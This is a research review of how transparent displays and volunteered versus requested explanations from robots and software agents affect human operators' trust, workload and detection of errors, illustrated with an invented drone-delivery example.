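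Seppelt and Lee had tried to prepare drivers for this by fading the shape from yellow to grey as the rain grew heavier. They found no benefit from the display in the rain, and they believe the fading made the freezing harder to see. The result is inconclusive. Drivers tended to turn the cruise control off in the rain, so they met few failures and braked in response to a sensor failure only 46 times in total. But the result points to a design problem that the drone display shares. A constraint can reveal a sensor fault only when the readings come from independent sources. If the software calculated the wind from the other two speeds instead of measuring it, the bars would always meet, however wrong one of those speeds was.

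An incomplete diagram can lead to worse decisions than no diagram. Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in which people estimated how likely different failures were from a diagram of possible causes. When the experimenters left out some causes, people tended to ignore them, even after being reminded that the diagram might be incomplete. Technical experts made the same mistake. In Smith's study of management decisions, people given a deliberately incomplete decision tree performed worse than people given no diagram. An operator whose map shows battery and wind constraints for every drone may likewise overlook a loose parcel, which the map doesn't show.

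An ecological display can be complete only if somebody knows the constraints. The physics of water, cars and aircraft is well understood, and McIlroy and Stanton (2015), reviewing the method's uses since 1992, found applications to many kinds of system. Agents that act on records and rules are harder to display this way. A program that rebooks freight has to respect the space on each ship, the delivery dates and the budget, and a designer could show all of these. But a booking can satisfy every one of them and still be wrong because the program misread what the customer wanted, and no conservation law connects the customer's wishes to the booking.

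Even a display that shows all the relevant physics leaves out the agent's intentions. The drone operator can see that the wind readings are inconsistent and that the battery won't last, but she has to infer that the software chose the hills because of the headwind. She also can't tell from the bars whether it will turn back when the sensor recovers.

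## Displays of an agent's plans and reasons

Only the planning software has the information the operator needs to learn why drone 4 chose the hills and whether it will turn back. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a model of what such software should display. It defines transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Later experimenters used the model to design displays for convoys, drones and computer games.

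The model has three levels, which it adapts from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The drone 4 column is invented.

| Level | What the display shows | A display that Chen and colleagues describe | A display for drone 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed actions | A dashed route on a map, which turns solid when the operator confirms it | A dashed line around the hills to the landing pad |
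| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it considered | Vehicle icons whose size shows how soon each could reach the target and whose opacity shows how well it suits the task | An arrow over the river marked "headwind 12 m/s" |
| 3 | Its forecasts, and how uncertain they are | Wide margins around a projected path when the agent is unsure how the flight will go | A shaded stretch of the route where the battery may run out |

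For the shaded stretch, suppose drone 4 uses between 3.2% and 3.8% of its charge per kilometre. Its remaining 40% will then last for 10.5 to 12.5 kilometres of a 14-kilometre route, so it will come down at least 1.5 kilometres short of the pad.

Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues don't think an operator always needs all three of their levels. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the forecast. The dashed line and the shaded stretch give the drone operator a reason to order drone 4 home. She needs the arrow only to work out that the drone could safely have followed the river. Of the three, only the arrow is wrong, because it alone depends on the broken wind sensor.

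The model can also cover what an agent will do if things change. Chen and colleagues describe a map for a vehicle that loses radio contact, which marks where contact was lost, where the vehicle was heading, where it will go now and where it will go once contact returns. A similar map would show whether drone 4 will rejoin the river route when its wind reading drops. For a robot that accompanies soldiers, they describe icons for information the robot lacks, such as the signal strength along a route. Drone 4's software could mark its headwind as an unconfirmed reading from a single sensor, even though it hasn't detected that the sensor is broken.

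Chen and colleagues also object to menus as the only way to see such details. The menu disappears when the operator moves on, so she has to remember its values, which adds to her workload. They would rather build the details into the icons.

### Showing doubt

Uncertainty is the hardest part of the model to display. Chen and colleagues conclude from earlier research that numerical probabilities confuse people, especially near 0% and 100%. A rise from 95% to 99% looks slight, but it increases the odds about fivefold, from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1. They suggest ranges and graphics instead, although they say research doesn't clearly show which method is best. In one air traffic study they cite, showing uncertainty with colours and symbols worked better than giving a single probability, but adding the projected path did not significantly improve accuracy.

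The wording of a display can also affect the operator's decision. People who see a choice in terms of losses tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss. Recalling drone 4 guarantees a failed delivery, while letting it fly on risks a crash. A label that reads "delivery will fail if recalled" could therefore push the operator towards letting it fly on, which is the worse choice. For military displays, Chen and colleagues recommend giving the chance of success instead of the chance of failure.

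### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

A good transparency display can lower people's trust in an agent, and should do so if it reveals that the agent is unreliable. Chen and colleagues therefore judge displays by how operators respond to correct and incorrect advice.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Disuse |
| Advice is wrong | Misuse | Correct rejection |

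An operator who rejects an agent's wrong advice can still choose another bad plan. Researchers have to count both how often operators follow correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, because an operator who accepts everything from an agent that is right two-thirds of the time will also be right two-thirds of the time without catching any errors.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants direct several kinds of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a second-best plan, so a participant who rejected the first still had the second to work from. Each participant worked at all three levels of transparency, so the researchers could compare the same person across levels.

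In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested whether seeing an agent's reasons stops people from accepting its bad advice out of habit. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of one manned vehicle, one ground robot and one drone. An agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour whenever the convoy approached a possible hazard, such as fog or heavy traffic, and 66% of its suggestions were right. Participants accepted or rejected each suggestion while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from their commander. Sixty people completed the first of two experiments.

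Each participant got one of three kinds of message. In the first, RoboLeader only recommended the detour. In the second, it added the reason. In the third, it also gave the time it had received the information, so participants could judge whether the report was out of date.

Wright and colleagues predicted that showing the agent's reasons would work best and that also showing the time of the information would overload people. When participants had information about their current route only, seeing reasons did reduce complacent behaviour. When the time was added, complacent behaviour returned, and participants performed worse and judged poorly how much to trust the agent. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity. An operator who reads that a fog report is 40 minutes old has to guess whether the fog has lifted, and may find it easier to accept the recommended detour.

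In the second experiment, participants also received information about the suggested detour. With that information, RoboLeader's reasons made little difference to complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Wright and colleagues suggest that knowing more about the surroundings can offset the harm from confusing reasons. This also supports showing the drone operator drone 2's wind reading beside drone 4's.

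They treated quick decisions as a possible sign of complacency, on the theory that people who decide quickly have thought less. Tatasciore's team instead counted faster decisions as a benefit of showing more reasoning. Faster decisions could indicate either, so the number of wrong suggestions people accept is the better evidence.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, urge caution for a different reason. From their work on nuclear control rooms, they conclude that transparency may be a powerful remedy for automation's hidden effects on single components of a complex system. The 747's autopilot had such an effect when it offset the failing engine. They warn designers not to assume the same of automation that behaves like an agent. An operator shown how far a controller has opened a valve only has to read a fact, but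 one shown a route planner's reasons also has to judge whether the plan is sensible.

### Which plan displays help

Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022), in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, compared six displays in an online game with 180 players. Players defended cities by shooting down missiles, 30% of which were heading somewhere harmless. In some sessions an agent aimed for the players and made the wrong choice 20% of the time. In other sessions players aimed for themselves with the help of one display. The table compares the results for these sessions with the same players' results without help.

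| Level in the study | Display | Change in share of dangerous missiles hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shapes marking threats and non-threats | −1 point |
| 1 | Numbers giving the order of priority | +4 points |
| 2 | Squares that are larger and more solid for more urgent threats | +7 points |
| 2 | Lines showing where each missile is heading | +3 points |
| 3 | Lines showing the order in which the agent would aim | −9 points |
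| 3 | A graph of how well the team is doing | 0 points |

The display of the agent's own plan performed worst, significantly worse than four of the other five displays. This may be because its lines crossed a busy screen and showed the agent's next moves, when players needed to know about the missiles. Players who had both this display and the aiming agent also took control less often than players with three of the other displays, although the agent was no more accurate for them.

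The results don't show that forecasts are harmful. Daronnat and colleagues put the agent's next moves at level 3, whereas Chen and colleagues put proposed actions at level 1 and reserve level 3 for expected outcomes, so "level 3" can mean different things in different experiments. The two level 1 displays also had different effects, so the level alone is a poor guide to whether a display will help.

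People's opinions of a display can differ from its effects. Daronnat and colleagues found that players' stated trust did not match how much they relied on the agent. They contrast this with the Mercado experiment, which linked transparency to greater reported trust. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an interface for unmanned vehicles, usability appeared to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, but performance rose and operators used important parts of the interface more. Designers who ask operators which version they like could end up removing the more useful one. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026) compares types of explanation in a simulator and measures preference separately from performance, workload, trust and situation awareness.

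Sometimes operators can learn what they need before they start. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes a simplified ship-navigation task in which participants used an imperfect decision aid. Those who were told in the instructions which features of the situation the aid used followed its advice more and performed better. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence beside each recommendation brought no benefit. If this carries over to drones, an operator who learns in training that detours depend on a single wind sensor might need less information on her map.

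### Whether more information means more work

Most experiments have not found that transparency increases workload, although Chen and colleagues expected it to because operators would have more to read. In the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Van de Merwe tested transparency in autonomous collision avoidance for ships and found that it affected situation awareness and performance but not mental workload. Van de Merwe, who also systematically reviewed earlier research, concluded that insight into a system's reasoning is an important condition for safe supervision.

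Others report similar results. Workload did not differ significantly between Daronnat's six displays. In *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) concluded from participants' own ratings that transparency can bring benefits without raising workload. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload*, Wright's team predicted that showing the agent's reasons would increase convoy operators' workload, but the NASA-TLX scores went against this hypothesis.

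One explanation is that a good display saves more work than it adds. An operator who can see why a drone left its route doesn't have to infer the reason from the weather, the battery and the map. The saving should shrink when several drones need explaining at once, because she can read only one explanation at a time.

### Several drones explaining themselves at once

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) designed their interface to push explanations without waiting for a request, because drone missions move quickly. In an early version, a box for each drone showed the event, the drone's response, the reason and details such as speed and altitude. When 26 students watched recorded missions, 83% could not understand or check all the simultaneous events.

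The researchers then moved a short description of the event (such as mist) and the response (such as flying lower) next to each drone on the map. The full box, now with pictures from the drone's camera, appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision fell below a set threshold. This reduces clutter, but a drone that is confidently wrong gets the shortest explanation. Drone 4 would be one of these, since its software has no information that would lower its confidence in the headwind.

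In a test of the new design, 78 online workers without drone experience each watched one 90-second video, and seven people with drone experience watched all five videos. The online workers rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire without its physical demand scale.

| Video | What the drones reported | Explanation | Median workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One drone: a person, by mistake | Short | 66.0 |
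| 2 | One drone: mist, correctly | Short | 72.5 |
| 3 | Two drones: mist, by mistake, and a person, correctly | Short | 86.0 |
| 4 | Two drones: mist, by mistake, and a person, correctly | Detailed | 84.5 |
| 5 | Two drones: a mechanical failure and a change of route, both correctly | Detailed | 74.0 |

Comparing the third and fourth videos gives the best test of detail. With short explanations, 64% of the workers understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% with detailed ones. Some of this difference may be chance, because only 78 workers were spread over the five videos. Detail made almost no difference to workload, which depended more on what happened in the video. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang attribute the fifth video's lower workload score to viewers not having to look back and forth between the map and the camera pictures.

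Simultaneous events also reduced checking. Over 80% of the workers looked at a drone's camera picture, or mentioned wanting to, when it alone reported something, but only about 20% reported looking at both pictures when two drones reported at once. One label on the drone operator's map may prompt her to compare drone 4 with drone 2, but if two labels appear at once, she may only have time to read them.

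The workers answered 23% of the questions about the situation correctly when the lone drone was wrong, and 62.5% when it was right. Five of the seven experienced people also believed a person was there when nobody was. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations make people more likely to accept what automation reports. The experiment can't establish this, because every video included explanations. It does show that people often believed false reports even when the camera picture on the same screen contradicted them.

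### Explanations that people see but don't read

People may not read an explanation even when they see only one at a time. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling people to pick the wrong answer to show they had read it. Of the people shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

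The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them. This also suggests that operators will miss plausible errors, since they have little reason to read the label beside a detour that looks sensible.

Compared with no explanation, highlighting the important data nearly doubled the time people took to make their final choice, a bar chart tripled it, and a written text quadrupled it. These differences add up in supervision. If each of six drones changes its plan every two minutes and explains each change, the operator gets 180 explanations an hour. These take four and a half minutes at 1.5 seconds each, and 36 minutes at 12 seconds each.

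Longer explanations were also more persuasive, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. For people with no experience of AI who read written explanations, the figures were 77% and 73%, so the text barely helped them tell good advice from bad. Overall, the AI's help raised people's accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, but they would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion, because the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

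### More information is not the same as unasked information

These experiments provide only indirect evidence about push and pull. Bhaskara's *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* reviews studies of how a system's transparency affects performance, response time, situation awareness, usability and workload. Such studies typically give some participants more information than others. In Wright's experiments, for example, participants who weren't shown reasons had no button for requesting them. The studies therefore compare displaying reasons with withholding them, whereas a designer choosing between push and pull wants to compare displaying reasons with making them available on request.

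A study of the first kind still sets rough limits on what a pull design could achieve. Suppose, with invented figures, that operators reject 50% of wrong advice without reasons and 70% when reasons are always visible. If reasons help as much when operators ask for them, the gain from pull depends on how often they ask when the advice is wrong. Tatasciore's students opened the details 41% of the time. If operators asked at that rate when the advice was wrong, pull would raise rejections from 50% to about 58%. If they asked every time the advice was wrong, rejections would reach 70%, and operators would have far less to read.

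The calculation leaves out how asking affects the person who asks. Someone who has asked a question may read the answer more carefully than someone who finds it on the screen, and the people who missed the hidden instruction had not asked for anything. But deciding whether to ask can add to workload, as some of Tatasciore's students reported.

An experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of push versus pull access, because it included both fixed displays and displays that students could open themselves. They concluded that letting people choose how much to see made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did.

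## Robots that explain unasked or only on request

The students in Tatasciore's experiment chose between two vehicles on a screen that did not move on until they answered. A robot keeps moving while its partner reads or types, so the partner has to divide attention between each message and the robot's next action. A few research teams have compared robots and software advisers that volunteer information with others that give it only on request. Chiou and colleagues, who also counted the five steps in a request, made the fullest comparison of explanations.

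### Four ways for a rescue robot to explain itself

Sixty people each worked with a robot that searched a partly collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. As navigators, the participants watched the robot's camera picture and had a paper map showing the building before the collapse and the robot's planned route. They marked every victim on the map, along with every place where the collapse had blocked a way or opened a new one. They exchanged text messages with the robot. A trained researcher on the other side of a wall secretly drove it and replied in scripted phrases.

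Each navigator completed two 20-minute missions, each with four blocked ways and four unexpected openings that could take the robot off its planned route. The second mission also had a wall that collapsed along the way and some critically injured victims whom the team had to reach within ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each navigator to one of four groups.

| Group | When the robot left its planned route | When the navigator asked why |
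|---|---|---|
| Always explain | It gave the reason unasked | It gave the reason |
| Explain if asked | It gave no reason | It gave the reason |
| Pull prime | It gave no reason | It gave the reason, and the navigator had practised asking |
| Never explain | It gave no reason | It replied that it could not help |

All four robots, including the one that never gave explanations, also sent routine messages, such as which room they would search next.

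The pull prime group was not in the original plan. The researchers added it because most pilot participants with the explain-if-asked robot did not ask for information, which left little to compare. The new group used the same robot after slightly different training. Its participants opened the practice conversation by asking the robot a question, whereas in the other groups the robot opened it. The researchers never told anyone to ask more questions, but they hoped that participants who started by asking would keep asking during the missions.

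Participants in the pilot knew what the robot could do and could type whatever they liked, yet most did not ask. Chiou and colleagues give no count, but asking was rare enough that they changed the design of the experiment.

### One comparison in six

Chiou and colleagues expected the robot that always explained to produce the best results but also a higher workload. They measured performance by the share of victims the navigator marked correctly, and shared situation awareness by the share of blocked ways and openings she marked correctly. They measured workload with the NASA-TLX questions and also asked navigators how much they trusted the robot.

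The groups did not differ significantly overall on any of these measures. The p-values were 0.73 for victims, 0.14 for changes to the building and 0.42 for workload. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the four strategies worked equally well, and researchers usually look for values below 0.05. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, so these results don't show that the strategies are equally good.

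The only direct sign that volunteering explanations helped is one pairwise comparison, in which navigators whose robot always explained were more accurate at marking changes to the building than those in the pull prime group (p = 0.020). But the researchers compared all six pairs of the four groups with a method that does not adjust for the number of comparisons. Even if the strategies worked equally well, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Multiplying 0.020 by six, the simplest correction, gives 0.12. Statisticians often use the unadjusted method only after an overall test has found a difference, and here the overall test found none.

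The always-explain group did not differ significantly from the never-explain group or from the explain-if-asked group, which had the same robot as the pull prime group. If hearing the reasons had made the maps more accurate, the gap should have been clearest between the always-explain and never-explain groups.

### What a moderate amount of explanation means

Chiou and colleagues also concluded that a moderate amount of explanation works best. They based this on regressions, which look for the combination of measured quantities that best predicts a score across all the groups. In the regression for accuracy on changes to the building, the number of explanations in a mission, n, contributes

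8.65 × n − 3.80 × n²

percentage points. Taken at face value, one explanation adds about 5 points, two add about 2, and three take away about 8. A moderate amount is therefore about one explanation in 20 minutes.

The researchers counted only the robot's answers to "why" questions as explanations, including implied questions such as "What about room 212?" They classed reasons the robot gave unasked as pushed information, along with messages such as "Room 205 is next". The formula therefore describes how often navigators asked why and got an answer. A navigator who has to ask three times in one mission has probably already lost track of the robot, and that may make her map worse, however good the answers are.

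The evidence on messages that robots send unasked is mixed. In the regression for changes to the building, a moderate number of messages from the robot was associated with the best scores. Chiou and colleagues describe the same pattern for victims, but their printed coefficients have the opposite signs, which would mean a moderate number was associated with the worst scores. Both regressions count each navigator's two missions as separate cases and account for only 15% and 21% of the variation in scores.

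### Practice in asking

The practice led the pull prime group to ask the robot for more information than any other group did, but the extra questions were mostly about the robot's location and progress. These navigators asked "why" about as often as the explain-if-asked group, and their extra messages did not improve their maps.

A person can ask a robot "where are you?" at any time because she always knows she might want the answer, but she asks "why did you skip that room?" only after noticing that it skipped the room. Practice in asking questions seems to make people talk more without helping them notice more. The operator of drone 4 might still benefit from routinely asking each drone for its status, since drone 4's reply would mention the hills route.

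Navigators whose robot always explained made the fewest requests. They may have had less need to ask, or they may have become passive, a risk the researchers had raised beforehand. Their maps were at least as accurate as the others', which favours the first interpretation. However, the robot made no mistakes, so the study could not show whether passive navigators would have missed them.

### Why the explanations may not have mattered

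The navigator could usually see the reason for a detour herself. If rubble blocked a doorway, it appeared on the robot's camera picture just before the robot turned away. Chiou and colleagues suggest that she needed an explanation only when she missed this. The drone operator cannot see the wind, so this result may not carry over to agents whose reasons are invisible.

They also suggest that explanations matter more when the partners' goals might conflict. The navigator and the robot shared the goal of finding victims, and a robot that walks around rubble raises no suspicion. Workload averaged 24.5 out of a possible 30, which also left little room for differences.

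Two differences between the groups complicate the comparison further. The hidden researcher sent significantly more unasked messages as the always-explain and pull prime robots than as the never-explain robot. Some of the extra messages in the always-explain group were the explanations themselves, but the design did not require extra messages in the pull prime group. The researcher may have responded to talkative partners by saying more. The always-explain group also reported less experience with Minecraft, averaging 3.27 on a scale from zero to seven, compared with 5.73 for the explain-if-asked group. The task did not require skill at the game, but people who know it well may find a building made of blocks easier to interpret, which would have hidden some of the benefit of explaining unasked.

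Chiou and colleagues recommend robots that offer likely explanations unasked and also answer questions. Requesting an explanation takes extra steps, which is a good argument for this design. The experiment supports the design only weakly, but nothing in the experiment counts against it.

### An adviser that speaks up or waits

*Communication Styles in Human-AI Teams Tasked with Urban Search and Rescue Missions* (Amresh, Cooke and Fouse, 2023) also used Minecraft, but its AI system gave advice instead of searching. Teams of three players had 15 minutes to rescue as many victims as possible from a collapsed office building. Each player was a medic, an engineer who cleared rubble or a fast-moving searcher, and could change roles during the game.

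In the first part of the study, 18 teams received written advice from a researcher posing as an AI system. Some of the advice gave orders, such as to go to the library, and some only described the situation, such as by pointing out uncleared rubble. Players acted on the descriptions more often than on the orders. Amresh and colleagues suggest that players may not have trusted the adviser enough to obey it, but accepted that it knew the state of the map. Most of the players also had experience of Minecraft and may have preferred their own judgement. The way compliance was counted may also have favoured descriptions, because a player who was already on her way to clear the rubble could count as following the advice.

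The second part compared push with pull, using a program with fixed rules in place of the researcher. Under push, the program messaged a player whenever certain conditions held, such as when the team had no engineer or when a medic had gone 30 seconds without saving anyone. Under pull, it gave advice only when a player asked for it, and players could not ask particular questions. Four teams each played 24 games over four weeks and switched modes halfway through.

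| | Push | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per game | 26.43 | 6.84 |
| Average time between messages | 34 seconds | 2 minutes 12 seconds |
| Share of advice followed | No significant difference | |
| Victims saved | No significant difference | |

The paper's abstract adds that participants seemed to respond more to push than to pull. They followed more advice in total under push, but only because they received nearly four times as much. If the extra advice had been valuable, following it should have saved more victims. Much of it probably told participants to do what they were about to do anyway, and some merely praised them for getting back on track.

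The result comes from only 12 people. The researchers also treated about 150 observations as independent in their tests, although the same few players produced all of them. Boredom may have made any difference harder to detect, since about halfway through the study several teams refused to change a strategy they considered good enough.

Players did ask for advice about seven times a game, unlike most of the pilot participants in Chiou's study. Asking was easier for them because they didn't have to work out a question and knew they wanted help saving more victims. An operator can't easily ask about a problem she hasn't noticed, but she could make a similar request, such as "anything I should know?" The answer would only be as good as the software's criteria for what matters.

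### Informing people and offering to act

In *Towards Genuine Robot Teammates*, by Edgar, Aygun and colleagues, each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and kept a spaceship running with the help of two robots. Each of the ship's three wings had 24 power tubes, which broke down over time. A damaged tube was lost for good unless the team repaired it within 90 seconds, although switching it off made it decay more slowly. To repair a tube, the participant had to switch it off, a robot had to mend it, and the participant had to switch it on again. Occasionally a voice read out map positions, which the participant had to record in the centre of the ship.

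The robots patrolled the wings on their own and could repair tubes in all three conditions. They differed in how they communicated.

- Reactive robots patrolled silently and gave information only when the participant asked for it.
- Active robots also reported how many tubes in a wing were damaged and which was worst.
- Proactive robots did the same, then asked whether to repair the worst tube and waited for a yes or no. If the participant agreed but did not switch the tube off within ten seconds, the robot asked whether she was going to.

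The two robots shared a record of what each had seen and told the participant. If one had reported a tube 15 seconds earlier, the other did not mention it. The second robot repeated the report if 35 seconds had passed or the tube was about to fail. This is a simple remedy for the stream of identical labels on the drone operator's map, since a warning reappears only when it has become more urgent or the operator may have forgotten it.

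Every participant worked with all three kinds of robot for seven minutes each. Edgar and colleagues recruited 28 people and analysed data from 23.

| | Reactive | Active | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 21.4% | 25.3% | 36.0% |
| Ship's power at the end | 27.0 | 33.1 | 41.4 |
| Average repair time | 183 s | 178 s | 162 s |
| Increase in pupil size | 6.7% | 1.8% | 1.6% |

The repair times include 200 seconds for every tube the team never repaired, so they reflect how many tubes the team saved as well as how fast it worked.

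Active robots volunteered the same information that participants had to request from reactive robots, but only proactive robots improved repairs significantly over reactive ones. Edgar and colleagues conclude that volunteering information is not enough and that robots also have to take the initiative in shared tasks. The evidence that initiative is necessary is weaker, because proactive robots beat active ones significantly on repair time but not on the share of tubes repaired or on the ship's power. Nobody tested a robot that offered to act without giving any information first.

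An offer saves the participant several steps. After an active robot's report, she had to decide whether to repair the tube, remember which one it was, choose a robot and give the order, and by then the robot might have left for another wing. When a proactive robot offered to do the repair, she only had to say yes. Similarly, the drone operator could receive the message "drone 4 will run out of charge before its pad", or the same message followed by "send it home?"

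The same design is dangerous when the agent is wrong. Drone 4 might ask, "Headwind over the river. Go round the hills?" The operator could approve the detour in a second while guiding another drone, and never look at drone 2. In the spaceship experiment, the damage the robots reported was real and repairing a tube was usually a good idea, so it could not show how often people approve bad proposals.

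### Workload in the pupils and on paper

Pupils widen when people think harder, so Edgar and colleagues used changes in pupil size to measure workload from moment to moment. By this measure, participants' workload was lower with the active and proactive robots than with the reactive ones, but their answers to the NASA-TLX questionnaire after the trials showed no significant difference. The researchers suspect the whole task was so stressful that people could not tell afterwards which trial had been easier.

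The pupil result would be important if it held up, because it suggests that volunteered messages can reduce effort that a questionnaire misses. But it comes from only 15 people, and the published statistics are consistent with a test that treated 900 readings, 20 from each person in each trial, as independent. Readings from the same person are alike, so such a test exaggerates how certain the difference is. The kind of robot accounted for only about 5% of the variation in pupil size. Situation awareness, which the researchers measured only with a questionnaire, did not differ between the robots.

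### Saying what and saying why

Edgar's robots volunteered facts and offers, but few reasons. In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen and colleagues (2022) tested whether giving reasons adds anything to giving facts. Each of their 72 participants searched a simulated disaster area online with RescueBot, an autonomous robot shown as a figure on a two-dimensional map. Each pair had ten minutes to deliver eight victims in a set order. The participants were split into four groups of 18, and each group worked with a different version of the robot.

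- The silent robot spoke only to ask for help it needed.
- The transparent robot reported what it knew, was doing and had decided, without giving reasons. (Verhagen's use of "transparent" is narrower than that of Chen's model, which includes reasons.)
- The explaining robot added the reason to each message.
- The adaptive robot gave each reason once and then dropped it. In the last five minutes, it sent only its most important messages.

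Participants could press buttons to tell the robot what they had found or meant to do, but they could not ask it for reasons. The experiment therefore compares different amounts of push and has no pull condition.

Each participant completed the task twice. In one version, the participant and the robot each had four victims and hardly needed each other. In the other, they shared all eight, and the robot needed help because it could not carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls. The researchers paused each task twice to ask eight questions about what the robot was doing, had found or would do next. Answering from memory tests situation awareness more strictly than rating one's own awareness afterwards.

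When the work was divided, participants with the silent robot answered 18.1% of the questions correctly, close to the 20% or so expected from guessing, since most questions had five possible answers. Participants with any of the three communicating robots did better. When the partners depended on each other, participants with the silent robot answered 56.2% correctly, and only those whose robot always gave its reasons did significantly better. People who need a partner watch it more closely, so its messages give them less new information.

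Supervising drones resembles the divided version. The six drones fly without the operator's help for most of the day, so she has little reason to follow what any one of them is doing. A plain statement of a drone's decision could therefore add a lot to what she knows.

Participants trusted the communicating robots more than the silent one and felt they understood them better, but reasons brought no clear gain in either over plain reports. Reasons did change behavior. Participants left more of the victims they had found for the explaining robot to carry than for the silent one, and they left more for the adaptive robot than for either the silent or the transparent one. RescueBot made no mistakes, so relying on it more was harmless, but relying more on drone 4 would not be.

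Verhagen and colleagues found no evidence that messages or reasons raised workload, and no advantage in team performance for any of the four robots. Teams performed better when participants knew more about the robot, which suggests that messages could help by increasing that knowledge. But people who are good at the task may also be better at understanding the robot.

### Comparing the four experiments

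| Experiment | Who starts the exchange | Task | Time pressure | Participants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiou and colleagues | The robot explains unasked, or the navigator asks why | Mapping a collapsed building | 20-minute missions, with a 10-minute limit for some victims | 60, in four groups | No significant overall difference in victims, map accuracy or workload |
| Amresh and colleagues, second part | The adviser sends advice, or a player asks for it | Rescuing victims in teams of three | 15-minute games | 12, in four teams that used both modes | Many more messages under push, with no difference in the share followed or in victims saved |
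| Edgar and colleagues | The participant asks, the robots inform, or the robots inform and offer to act | Repairing a spaceship's power tubes | About 90 seconds per tube | 23, who used all three kinds of robot | More repairs when robots informed and offered to act, but not when they only informed |
| Verhagen and colleagues | The robot, with different amounts of information | Finding and delivering victims | 10 minutes | 72, in four groups | Communication raised trust and understanding, and reasons raised reliance |

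In the three experiments that compared push with pull, volunteering information did not by itself significantly improve people's task performance. It did no measurable harm either. People whose robots volunteered information did not report a higher workload in any of the three experiments that asked about it, and none found that unasked messages made people less aware of the situation.

The experiments differ in what the robot or adviser volunteered, so their results can't be combined directly. The adviser in Amresh's experiment volunteered advice, Edgar's robots volunteered damage reports, and only Chiou's team compared the same explanations given unasked and on request. Experiments on drone crews with a simulated AI pilot have compared volunteered and requested information over longer missions, but mostly information other than reasons.

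All four tasks were simulations, and most participants were young and recruited through universities or video games. Professional operators might ask for explanations more often, because they know a detour can signal a problem, or less often, because they have seen many harmless ones.

### What none of them timed

None of these experiments measured whether people noticed an agent's mistake and intervened in time. Chiou's robot and RescueBot made no mistakes, so their partners had nothing to correct. Edgar's 90-second limit comes closest to a deadline for intervening, and the share of tubes repaired shows how often the team met it. But the team was responding to failing tubes rather than robot errors, and participants could see the damage themselves.

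Situation awareness is an imperfect substitute for measuring whether people intervene in time. A navigator can mark every blocked doorway correctly by the end of a mission but have noticed half of them too late to act. The experiments also did not separate reasons given before a deviation from reasons given afterwards. Experiments on explanations of robot failures have tried to do this.

Researchers could test this directly by giving the robot a fault that its partner can correct and recording when the fault begins, when the partner first asks about it or looks at the right information, when she acts, and when acting stops being useful. They could then see whether a volunteered explanation helps her notice the fault sooner or only saves her from typing a question.

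Such a test needs larger groups than any of these experiments had. Suppose half of operators step in on time when they have to ask, and 70% do when the robot explains unasked. With one fault per person, researchers would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Chiou's groups had 15 and Verhagen's had 18. Giving each participant ten faults would take fewer people, but after the first fault they would be looking out for the next, unlike the drone operator, who has had months of detours with nothing wrong.

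## Volunteered and requested information in drone crews

Researchers counted what members of human teams told each other unasked before anyone tested talkative robots. Butchibabu (2016) traces the usual measure, the anticipation ratio, to work by Entin and Serfaty (1999) and others. It is

anticipation ratio = information given ÷ information requested

Suppose a pilot, a photographer and a navigator who knows the route use one drone to photograph targets. Before each target, they have to share four facts: its name, the lowest altitude allowed there, the drone's current altitude and the time until the target is in range. In one crew, the pilot asks the navigator for the name and then for the altitude limit, the photographer asks the pilot for the current altitude, and the pilot volunteers only the time. The exchange takes seven messages, and the ratio of facts given to requests is four to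 three, or about 1.3. In a second crew, the navigator volunteers the name and the limit, the pilot volunteers the time, and the photographer still has to ask for the current altitude. This crew shares the same four facts in five messages, and its ratio is 4.

The extra messages needed to request information matter most when everyone is busy, because each question takes time from both the person who asks and the person who answers, and the asker may have to wait. Butchibabu cites research in which teams that relied less on explicit requests worked faster under time pressure and made fewer errors under heavy workload. Teams can rely less on requests only if each member knows what the others will need and when.

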